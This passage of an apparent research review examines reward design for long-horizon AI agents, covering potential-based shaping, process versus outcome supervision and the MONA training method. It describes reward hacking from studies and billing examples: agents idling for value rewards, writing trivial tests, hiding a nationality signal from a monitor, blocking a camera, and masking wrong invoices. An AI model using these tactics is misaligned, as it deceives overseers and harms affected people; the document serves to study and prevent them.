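If a developer uses value estimates as rewards, it matters whether the agent is rewarded for the estimate itself or for the change since the last checkpoint. Suppose the billing project's estimate reaches 0.60 and the agent then idles for five checkpoints. After the customers move to the new system, a few records need repair, so the estimate falls to 0.55. The system then completes its year successfully.

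| Event | Estimate or result | Reward if levels are paid | Reward if changes are paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finishes the code | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Agent idles for five checkpoints | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Customers move over | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| System gets through its year | 1 | 1.00 | +0.45 |
| Total | | 5.15 | 0.60 |

Rewarding the agent for the level of the estimated value makes idling its most rewarded behavior. An agent that idled and whose system then failed would receive 4.15, while one that finished promptly and succeeded would receive 2.15. If the reward is instead the change in the estimate, idling earns nothing, success earns 0.60 with or without the delay, and failure earns −0.40.

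The reward for any single change in estimated value is noisy. The +0.20 for finishing the code is the difference between an estimate from 40 old projects and one from 20 rollouts, and its standard error is about 0.13. However, if the reward at one checkpoint is too large, the excess is subtracted from a later reward, because the later reward is measured from the inflated estimate.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based shaping, adds an extra reward to the ordinary one each time the agent moves from state s to state s′:

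F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential, Φ, is a function that assigns a number to every state, and here it would be the value estimate. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole task telescope, meaning that each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

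With discounting, the extra rewards sum to γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The designer sets the potential of the finished task to zero, so the last extra reward subtracts the last estimate when the real result arrives. With γ = 1, the agent's total reward is therefore R − Φ(s₀). The starting estimate is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which policy gets the highest total. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the extra rewards if and only if it is optimal without them.

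This holds even if the estimates are wrong. If the overseer mistakenly values the billing system at 0.90 after the switch, the agent receives +0.20 for the code, +0.30 for the switch, and R − 0.90 at the end of the year, which still adds up to R − 0.40.

The theorem covers which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. Wrong estimates can still reinforce poor actions for a long time, and a developer who stops training on the day of the switch will have rewarded the agent for the 0.90. If the result never arrives, the agent permanently keeps the reward from the last estimate. Its total is then Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the best policy is whichever one produces the highest final estimate.

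Choudhury trained an agent to maximise a process reward model's score, with no separate reward for succeeding at the task. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its score on held-out tasks kept rising. The reward model had learned from 10,000 rollouts, and the agent had found behaviour that those rollouts did not cover. An optimiser also tends to pick whichever option the model overrates most. Choudhury tried training several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would expose the problem, but all their scores rose together. The problem showed up only when actual success was measured, which takes a year for a billing system.

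The rewards also stop cancelling out if the overseer calculates them inconsistently. Suppose the agent is rewarded for reaching 0.60, and the company then retrains its estimator, which now rates the same state at 0.50. The next reward must still be measured from 0.60, or the agent keeps 0.10 that it didn't earn. Rewarding only increases is worse, because an agent could repeatedly break an invoice rule, lowering the estimate from 0.60 to 0.50, and then fix the violation to collect 0.10.

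### Confusing a state's value with its reward

A developer can accidentally reward an agent for idling by rewarding the level of value its work has reached. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how this happens and how much damage it can do. In the paper, a reward measures what is good about a state in itself, while a value also counts the good things the state is expected to lead to. A half-built billing system has value to the company only because it may become a working one.

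Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in the common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can move to an intermediate state, where the reward is -1 per step, and then to a goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state for a long wait. Suppose M is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. An agent that keeps repeating this cycle earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the developer changes the intermediate state's reward to 5 because that state leads to the goal. The agent can now earn 5 per step by staying there, compared with about 1.03 by repeating the cycle, so it stays. Under the true reward, it loses 1 at every step, the worst possible outcome.

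Marklund and colleagues prove that if the developer's reward function includes any fixed share of the value, however small, the best policy under it stays in the intermediate state forever, provided the reward for reaching the goal is large enough and the wait is long enough. The proof covers only their three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever large rewards are rare and an agent can linger in promising states that achieve nothing. Long projects fit that description well. For example, a billing system completes its first year only once, but an agent can keep it nearly ready for months before then.

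Human feedback is a likely source of the confusion. In a common training method, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their choices, on the assumption that they judge only what happens in each clip. But people naturally prefer the clip that seems more likely to lead to a good outcome. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose this way between single steps, a program given enough comparisons learns the value function, plus a constant, and uses it as the reward. An engineer who keeps approving the billing agent's work because it looks promising may be causing the same confusion.

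Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which an agent whose reward function was learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting the learned reward without finishing the level.

Rewarding the advantage would avoid this in principle, since an action that makes no progress has no positive advantage. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues, which notes that the best policies remain best when the reward is the exact optimal advantage. But when Knox and colleagues used learned approximations, their agents performed poorly in a set of test environments. An overseer of long projects will only ever have approximations, so how well rewarding changes in estimated value works still depends on how good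 the estimates are and whether the final result eventually corrects them.

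## Rewarding steps or rewarding results: what the experiments show

A developer who distrusts value estimates can rely on outcome-based or process-based supervision alone. Researchers have compared the two since 2022, first on school mathematics and more recently on agents.

### The case for each

One advantage of rewarding results is that the reward measures what the developer wants. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that if a trustworthy program checks the result, the agent has few ways to earn reward without doing the work. Nobody needs to mark the steps or even understand them. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of computer chip design, where a developer can score a finished layout on its area and power consumption, but scoring each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

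A single final reward quickly becomes less informative as the task grows. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) analyses a simple case where an agent solves n separate number puzzles and earns a reward only if all of them are right. If it solves each with probability p, the ratio of training signal to noise is proportional to p^(n/2). At p = 0.8, going from 10 puzzles to 40 reduces that ratio about 28-fold.

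Step rewards avoid this problem and don't have to wait for the final result. Uesato and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of the tampering that worried Ought, in which an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction learns to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, changing their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that changed them. But the judge has to know what a good step looks like, and an agent may exploit a trained judge's errors, as Choudhury's agent did.

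### Two experiments on mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of outcome-based and process-based supervision, using primary-school math word problems. For outcome-based supervision, they had their model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on the ones with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. For process-based supervision, they trained the same model to imitate worked solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave its most common answer.

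The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% for the model trained on outcomes and 22.3% for the one trained on steps. Among solutions with correct final answers, human raters found at least one reasoning mistake in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the step-trained model's. One solution used the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" to reach the right number of face masks. The raters often disagreed, and counting only the mistakes that both raters saw lowers the figures to 7.9% and 4.8%.

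The paper's abstract reports a more striking fall in reasoning errors, from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this does not measure the gain from supervising steps. The 14.0% comes from a larger model that other researchers had published earlier. The 3.4% comes from a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained against a reward model that had learned only from final answers. A fairer comparison lets a reward model choose among the 96 solutions in both cases. Reasoning errors were then 12.4% for the outcome-trained model and 4.4% for the model trained to imitate human solutions, or 3.5% if the reward model had also learned from human step labels.

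A reward model trained on final answers can improve reasoning because it also learns to judge the steps. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, such a model's scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They also warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the warning. Judges rewarded only for their final verdicts got better at finding the first wrong step, but the gain on agent tasks was 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, less than in mathematics. Agents often fail because they omit something, which leaves no wrong step to find.

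*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for judging steps, using GPT-4 on harder competition problems. The researchers, at OpenAI, had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, then trained a reward model to predict the labels. The model scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. When it picked the best of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, 78.2% of its picks were correct. On 234 questions from recent school exams and mathematics contests, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

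Those two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller, controlled comparison. Their large step-trained model marked identical sets of solutions for several small models, in place of human labellers. They trained some small models on the position of the first mistake, some only on whether the large model had found any mistake, and some only on whether the final answer was correct. The models trained on the position of the mistake performed best at every amount of data. The second group's labels already excluded correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, so the location itself must have been useful.

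Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more feedback than Uesato and colleagues, and any of these could explain the larger gap. They also did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment shows that step labels produce a better judge of finished solutions, but not what happens when an agent trains against that judge.

### Whether outcomes lack information

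Step labels are expensive, so it matters whether outcomes lack the necessary information or training methods fail to extract it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcomes contain nearly all of this information, provided that past runs cover the right situations.

In their setting a run has H steps, each step earns a reward, and the result is the sum. One learner sees every reward and another sees only the total. The second learner can search for a function r̂ that assigns a reward to each state and action so that the sums match the totals in half of its data. It then uses r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half and proceeds as the first learner would. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error about the performance of a new policy π satisfies

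|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

J(π) is the policy's true expected result, J_r̂(π) is the learner's estimate and n is the number of past runs. |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and ≲ leaves out a constant. The power of H reflects the extra runs needed when the learner sees only totals. For a fixed error, doubling the number of steps raises the bound on the runs needed eightfold. This growth is polynomial, though many researchers had expected it to be exponential.

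The coverage assumption is that C is not too large:

C = the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of d_π(s, a) / d_past(s, a)

Here d_π(s, a) is how often the new policy reaches state s and takes action a, and d_past(s, a) is how often the policy that produced the past runs did. Suppose a new billing agent always recalculates the old invoices before the switch, while earlier agents in the same position did so one time in ten. Then C is at least 10. If no earlier agent did it, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

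Jia and colleagues proved that the condition depends on C, which compares the policy with past data at individual steps, even though an outcome belongs to a whole run. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the state records only the number of the step. If past agents chose at random, they took each option half the time, so C is 2 for a policy that always takes the first option. The condition uses that 2, although only about one past run in a million would have followed the policy from start to finish.

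But this relies on different runs passing through the same states. A language model chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. If the state includes that whole history, two runs rarely share a state after the first few steps, and C in the example rises to about a million. Learning from outcomes is then still not much worse than learning from step rewards, but both may require an impractical number of runs.

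The theorem's step rewards are also the true amounts that each step adds to the result, not an engineer's opinions. A billing system's result arrives only at the end of its year, so its true step rewards are zero until then, and both learners get the same information. To reward an earlier step, a developer needs a value. Jia and colleagues also proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best, whereas using action values as rewards can mislead the learner.

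Without good coverage, learning from total rewards alone can take exponentially more runs than learning from step rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a family of two-step tasks whose rewards depend on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees both rewards needs roughly d²/ε² runs to come within ε of the best possible result. One that sees only the total needs at least on the order of e^(cd) runs to come within 0.1, where c is a constant. Doubling d quadruples the first number and squares the second. So the gap can be exponential even in a short task if its reward is complicated enough. The paper also shows that, under good coverage, an exploring agent that sees only totals needs little more than H times as many runs as one that sees step rewards. Coverage is likely to be poor for a new kind of long project, with few past runs and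 many possible actions.

### Agents that fail every attempt

Many recent agent experiments use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which needs no value estimates. The agent attempts the same task n times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the probability that a group contains both a success and a failure:

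P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. At p = 0.05, P is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32.

In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) show what happens when p is too low. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 3,200 software and repair tasks. With outcome rewards alone, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 11.2% to 15.9%, improving quickly at first and then fluctuating. After training, the model could solve 8.1% of the training tasks it had failed at the outset.

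The proposed remedy, SPLICE, starts from a failed attempt. A much larger model picks a point where the attempt went wrong and writes three short continuations from there. The small model then finishes the job three times from each continuation, and the share of finished versions that pass the final tests is an estimate of that continuation's action value. The small model learns to imitate the continuations that led to at least one success, with more weight on those that succeeded more often.

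In one task, the software crashed when it tried to save an empty array. The agent's failed attempt had passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests for the bug, because the agent had fixed the reported example but not the underlying fault. None of the three runs from the first continuation succeeded, one of three from the second did, and all three from the third did, so training gave the second continuation a weight of 0.12 and the third a weight of 0.88.

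SPLICE raised the benchmark score to 25.7% and the share of initially failed tasks solved to 18.9%. Much of this gain came from the larger model's help, since training on that model's complete solutions and then on outcomes reached 24.4%. The value estimates also contributed. Weighting all the successful continuations equally gave 23.7%, and imitating a single continuation without testing it gave 21.2%. When Hou and colleagues used the stronger Qwen3.5-9B, which began at 53.2%, SPLICE's lead over outcome rewards shrank to 2.8 points.

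Pu and colleagues argue that outcome rewards suffice if the agent explores enough. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as messaging and payments. The reward was 1 if the agent's work passed every final test and 0 otherwise, and each group contained 32 attempts. The agent averaged 79.5% on ordinary test tasks. Giving it partial credit for the fraction of tests passed lowered the score by 1.8 points, and cutting the groups to 8 attempts lowered it by 16.4.

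The partial-credit result is best read as a tie, because each variant was trained only once and the 1.8-point difference amounts to about three of the 168 test tasks. The experiment also didn't test a step judge, since the partial credit came from the same final tests. Training with smaller groups did much worse, partly because it involved fewer attempts overall. Still, the experiment is good evidence that outcome rewards can work on tasks that take dozens of actions.

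The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. On the 1,771 hardest training tasks used by Hou and colleagues, the untrained model succeeded 0.2% of the time. If each task had that success rate, a group of 32 attempts would contain a success only about 6% of the time, and raising that to 81% would take around 830 attempts per group. Exploring more makes sense when an agent succeeds occasionally, but when it almost never succeeds, the first successes have to come from something else.

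Other recent studies often report smaller gains from step signals. On questions whose answers draw on several documents, Xu and colleagues used outcome rewards alone for the first 50 updates, then mixed in their checks of intermediate work. *WoVR+* (2026) covers a robot that packs a phone in four stages, and *ViStep-RL* (2026) agents that work from images.

| Task | Success without step signal | Success with it | Step signal | Source |
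|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, weaker model | 15.9% | 25.7% | Continuations by a larger model, valued by rollouts | Hou and colleagues |
| Software repair, stronger model | 58.4% | 61.2% | The same | Hou and colleagues |
| Everyday apps | 79.5% | 77.7% | Credit for each final test passed | Pu and colleagues |
| Questions across documents | 57.7% | 60.2% | Checks on evidence and actions | Xu and colleagues |
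| Packing a phone | 50% | 55% | A reward for each stage | *WoVR+* |
| Tasks with images | 23.8% | 25.8% | A reward for each change in progress | *ViStep-RL* |

In the robot experiment, stage rewards raised the share of groups that provided a learning signal from 51% to 94%, but success rose by only five points, so more signal did not bring a proportionate gain in results. The experiment with images also supports the warning about rewarding levels of value. When the researchers rewarded the agent's current progress at every step instead of the change in progress, success fell to 22.6%, lower than with no progress reward.

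Reliable judgments of each step seem to matter more than frequent rewards. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared two methods that give finer-grained credit. Both helped agents keep their gains with fewer turns in FrozenLake, a simple game of crossing a grid without falling through the ice, but neither did so effectively on more realistic programming and database tasks. The judge's ability matters too. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) found that whether scores for an agent's process predict anything useful, once the outcome and cost are known, depended on the size of the judging model. Showing the judge the reference solution made little difference to how well it told good work from bad. Showing it the outcome made a substantial difference, but an overseer can't do that when the results are a year away.

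### When the result takes a year

In nearly all of these studies, a program can check the result within minutes of the agent finishing, which is not possible for the billing project. Even benchmarks built to be long are short compared with that project. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) follows runs for up to three hours. Average scores rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end, but 65 runs finished clearly below their score at an earlier checkpoint.

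In *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) include a task that is closer to work without a checkable result, a role-played conversation in which each character has private goals. A model scores the finished conversation, and the training method converts preferences between conversations into rewards for individual turns. They report that goal completion increased by up to 48%. But the score is available as soon as the conversation ends, and it is still a model's judgment.

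None of these comparisons trained an agent on results that took months to arrive. The closest evidence comes from outside agent research, in the eighteen-month revenue predictions of *Targeting for long-term outcomes*. But the company in that study did not make hundreds of decisions that each depended on earlier ones, and it had many customers to learn from.

The delay would rule out the way these agents train. Pu and colleagues ran 90 rounds of training, each using only attempts by the current agent. A developer could start every attempt in a round at once, but if the results took a year, 90 rounds would take 90 years. Training on older attempts could avoid this wait, but it can lower the score. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, splitting each batch into two updates, so that the second used attempts from an agent one update out of date, lowered the score by 17.4 points. Hou and colleagues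 used slightly stale attempts without much loss, so the effect varies with the method, but neither study used attempts that were a year old.

The theorem about outcomes does not help a company that has few outcomes. With 40 finished billing systems and 20 steps per project, H^(3/2)/√n is about 14. The result can only lie between 0 and 1, so the bound rules nothing out, even before allowing for poor coverage. SPLICE would also need nine completed continuations for each failure it repairs, so the company would have to wait a year for them or trust a simulator.

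Some lessons should still apply. Uesato and colleagues found that a right answer can hide bad reasoning, which is more dangerous when the "answer" is an invoice test on the day of the switch and the real result comes later. Lightman and colleagues found that it is useful to know where a mistake lies, though this requires somebody who can recognise it. But they could test their judge against thousands of known answers. An overseer who adopts a step judge for year-long projects can test it only on old or shorter projects, and should trust it less the more the new work differs from them.

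Uesato and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and rewarding steps elsewhere. When results come late, a third consideration is whether anyone can judge the steps well, which the lack of a good outcome measure doesn't guarantee. The table below applies the evidence to all three considerations. Nobody has tested it on year-long tasks, so its lower rows are judgements. "Approval in advance" means rewarding a step for how useful an overseer expects it to be, as the training method MONA does.

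| Result arrives | What someone can check now | Trust in the step judge | Choice of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Everything that matters | High or low | Reward the result. If every attempt fails, add step values from rollouts. |
| Within hours | The answer, though bad work can pass | High | Reward the result and the soundness of the steps. |
| Within hours | The answer, though bad work can pass | Low | Improve the test, then reward the result. |
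| After months | The likeliest causes of failure | High or low | Reward changes in a value estimate built on those checks, and correct it when results arrive. |
| After months | Very little | High, because past judgements predicted results | Use approval in advance, and keep testing the judge against late results. |
| After months | Very little | Low | Train on shorter tasks instead, and collect results from this one. |
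| Never | Some properties of the work | High, from similar work that did produce results | Reward the checks and use approval in advance. |
| Never | Very little | Low | Do not train on the task. Have a person decide whether to use each piece of work. |

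## Rewarding steps an overseer approves in advance

When a result is months away and little can be checked in the meantime, an overseer can still judge whether the agent's next step looks like a good idea. The overseer bases an approval reward on that judgment, without seeing what the step leads to. This suits slow projects, but researchers developed it mainly because it can stop an agent from benefiting if it uses early steps to set up undeserved rewards later.

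Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each action using only that action's own reward, but the overseer considers how the action will affect the rest of the task when giving approval.

### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

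In this work, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes one undesired action that earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the high reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

The billing agent commits a single-step hack if it writes a progress report that flatters the engineer who scores it. If it instead writes tests that cover only one month of invoices, and then writes rules that work only for that month, it commits a multi-step hack, because the rules would have failed thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks harder to catch. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and a long plan can lead to situations that no overseer has seen before.

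### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that maximises its reward now plus its expected rewards later:

r(s_t, a_t) + E[γ × r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + γ² × r(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + …]

A MONA agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t)

where r_I is the reward the action earns immediately and r_A is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

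Suppose a reviewer scores the billing agent's tests, and a program then scores its invoice rules by the share of those tests they pass. The reviewer gives thorough tests 0.9 and thin tests 0.8. The agent's rules would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the thin ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting uses the total scores, 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.8 for thin ones, so it favours thin tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the reviewer's score alone, so it favours thorough tests. Even if the reviewer missed the problem and gave both sets 0.9, the MONA agent would gain nothing by writing thin tests, while the ordinary agent would gain 0.4.

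Rewarding individual steps does not by itself prevent multi-step hacking. If a developer scores every step but trains the agent on the sum of the scores, the agent can still give up a little reward at one step to gain more at another.

MONA can in principle produce very capable agents. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reward equals the value an optimal agent would get from the next state, the MONA agent is optimal too. If the reward equals the value a human expert would get from that state, the agent picks the action with the highest action value under the expert's policy. By a standard theorem, an agent that does this in every state does at least as well as the expert.

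Real approval is less accurate, and MONA has no built-in way to correct it. In the earlier example, the billing system gets through its year 75% of the time if the agent runs the invoice check and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose the overseer wrongly believes that skipping the check gives an 80% chance of success. A MONA agent learns to skip the check, and a failed year does not undo what it learned. With potential-based shaping, the real result would eventually cancel the overseer's mistake. MONA omits that correction to remove the incentive to manipulate later rewards.

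### Why the agent stops preparing for later rewards

The paper's Theorem 3.1 formalizes this change in incentives with a causal influence diagram. The diagram has arrows from the agent's decision to whatever that decision affects, and it marks the quantities that training rewards. An earlier result about such diagrams shows that the agent has an incentive to control something if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to a rewarded quantity.

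In ordinary reinforcement learning, a decision affects the next state and, through it, every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. MONA rewards a decision only through its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Later states can't affect either one, so the agent has no incentive to control those states.

The proof is only a few lines long because it relies mostly on the diagram, which assumes that approval does not depend on later states. If someone calculates approval from what happens later, the diagram needs new arrows and the old incentive returns. Even when the assumption holds, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, and the agent may still act differently.

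### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first setting, the agent, a small Google model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

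After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code called Python's sorting function. MONA scored lower on the reward the researchers could observe but higher on thorough tests they kept out of training. This held across ten runs of each method. The MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training, but the training did not reinforce this.

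The second setting used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewrite. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

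The ordinary agent scored close to 1 and almost never triggered the monitor. Its rewritten applications carried a hidden signal of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance. The monitor may have had little effect on these results. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid them, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality.

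The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, where the agent should push only one into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so it can nearly double its reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. This is a simple model of an agent tampering with its sensors. As the approval signal, the researchers used each state's exact value for an agent that plays as intended, sometimes with random noise added.

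Agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When approval was noisier, an agent had to look further ahead to perform well, but even with a lot of noise the researchers found a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. They also applied MONA training to an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so, which shows that the change in incentives matters even when an agent has already discovered the hack.

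The three settings demonstrate the mechanism well, but the researchers chose them because ordinary training would lead to hacking there. Two of the tasks had only two steps. In the third, the researchers could calculate the right approval because they already knew the intended solution, which an overseer of a billing project does not know.

### When approval comes from running the task forward

One way to improve the overseer's foresight is to observe what a step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting by giving each rewritten application to a frozen model, one that training does not change, which then made the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval reward for the rewriting step. The agent still learned only from the reward for its current step, and it could not coordinate with its own later decisions because the frozen model made them.

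The hacking came back, and the agent quickly learned to rewrite applications in ways that led the frozen model to use an applicant's nationality without being told what it was. When the researchers changed the nationality on an application, the decisions changed again. This did not happen when approval came from a model that judged the rewritten application without seeing a decision. Short-sighted training had not protected the agent's incentives in the first case, because the approval reward depended on the later result.

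Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step hacking, but the label is debatable because the agent in training needs only one action to earn the reward, even though the undesired strategy still spans both steps of the task. In a separate analysis, they also gave the ordinary agent's rewritten applications to a frozen model. Early in training, the frozen model's decisions earned nearly as much as the agent's own, so the hack needed little coordination. Later, the agent's own decisions earned much more, which suggests that it had learned to use signals the frozen model could not read as well. They compare the hack in the approval experiment to the early, uncoordinated kind. The approval experiment therefore shows that an agent can exploit whoever finishes the task, but not that an agent again learned to coordinate with itself. The exploit still harms applicants whose nationality decides their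 loan.

This finding is a problem for Choudhury's process reward model, AgentPRM and SPLICE, which all score steps using the results that followed them. Such scores can be accurate value estimates, but Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval calculated from the consequences of the agent's actions, because it rewards anything that raises the measured result, including hiding a failure.

Suppose the billing overseer rewards changes in the earlier rollout estimate, which was 0.60 after week two, and counts a run as a failure if the system records a wrong invoice. The agent then adds a rule that files disputed invoices as "pending", and 18 of the next 20 runs count as successes. This raises the estimate to 0.90, so the agent earns 0.30 for the rule, though customers receive the same wrong invoices as before. An engineer who judged the rule in advance might not realise that it hides wrong invoices,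 but would also have no reason to think it makes the system much better, so the agent would earn little by proposing it.

The overseer can still run the simulation to help decide whether to accept the finished work. The incentive problem arises when the simulated result becomes a reward. Even then, a developer might reasonably take the risk if the simulation measures everything that matters for the task. The loan experiment shows that scoring one step at a time does not protect against hacking if the score depends on the task's final result. But it is a single two-step example, and it does not show how often rollouts would cause hacking on ordinary work.

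### From foresight to observed results

Farquhar and colleagues set out six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The billing examples below are illustrations.

| Source of approval | Billing example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | An engineer approves a database design they could complete | The agent can't use a plan that the engineer couldn't carry out |
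| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | An engineer approves a design because the agent could probably complete it | The engineer may misjudge the agent or the design |
| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | A research team or prediction market estimates the design's value | The predictor may foresee a hack and score it highly |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | An engineer completes the system and measures how it runs | The agent may steer the engineer into completing a hack |
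| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent completes the system and a program simulates its year | Most of the incentives of ordinary training return |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The company waits a year and uses the result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. This method allows the agent more freedom than the first, because people can often recognise a good plan they could not have produced.

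With the third method, an overseer might approve a hack that the forecasters have noticed, because the overseer sees only their forecast. For example, traders in a prediction market on the loan agent's reward might notice the hidden signal of nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. For the billing system, asking forecasters whether customers will receive correct invoices would be safer than asking whether the system will record any errors. The overseer would still rely on the forecasters to explain anything suspicious, because a probability alone doesn't show their reasons.

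An overseer who approves steps in advance can still look at each step's immediate result. A co-author of the paper recommended this for computer-using agents in comments on a companion post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, since it would prevent many simple errors. The billing overseer could compare the databases straight after the agent copies the records and include the match in that step's reward. MONA allows direct checks like this one, but not a score based on how the project later turned out. Late results can also teach the overseer to judge future projects better.

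The researchers argued for this ranking but tested only parts of it. They left open how much safety a developer loses and how much performance it gains by moving from one method to the next.

### Replacing exact approval with a learned overseer

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test how MONA behaves with imperfect approval. Heath first checked the original comparison between an ordinary agent and a MONA agent with exact approval, using the DeepMind team's released data rather than new full-length training runs. In those data, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of games and did the intended task in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9%.

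The new part of the work replaced exact approval with two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely a move was to be part of intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to be part of a hack. The approval reward was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent again never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of games.

That result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to block a camera. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacks, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer can avoid rewarding a hack without recognising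 it.

### Objections and replies

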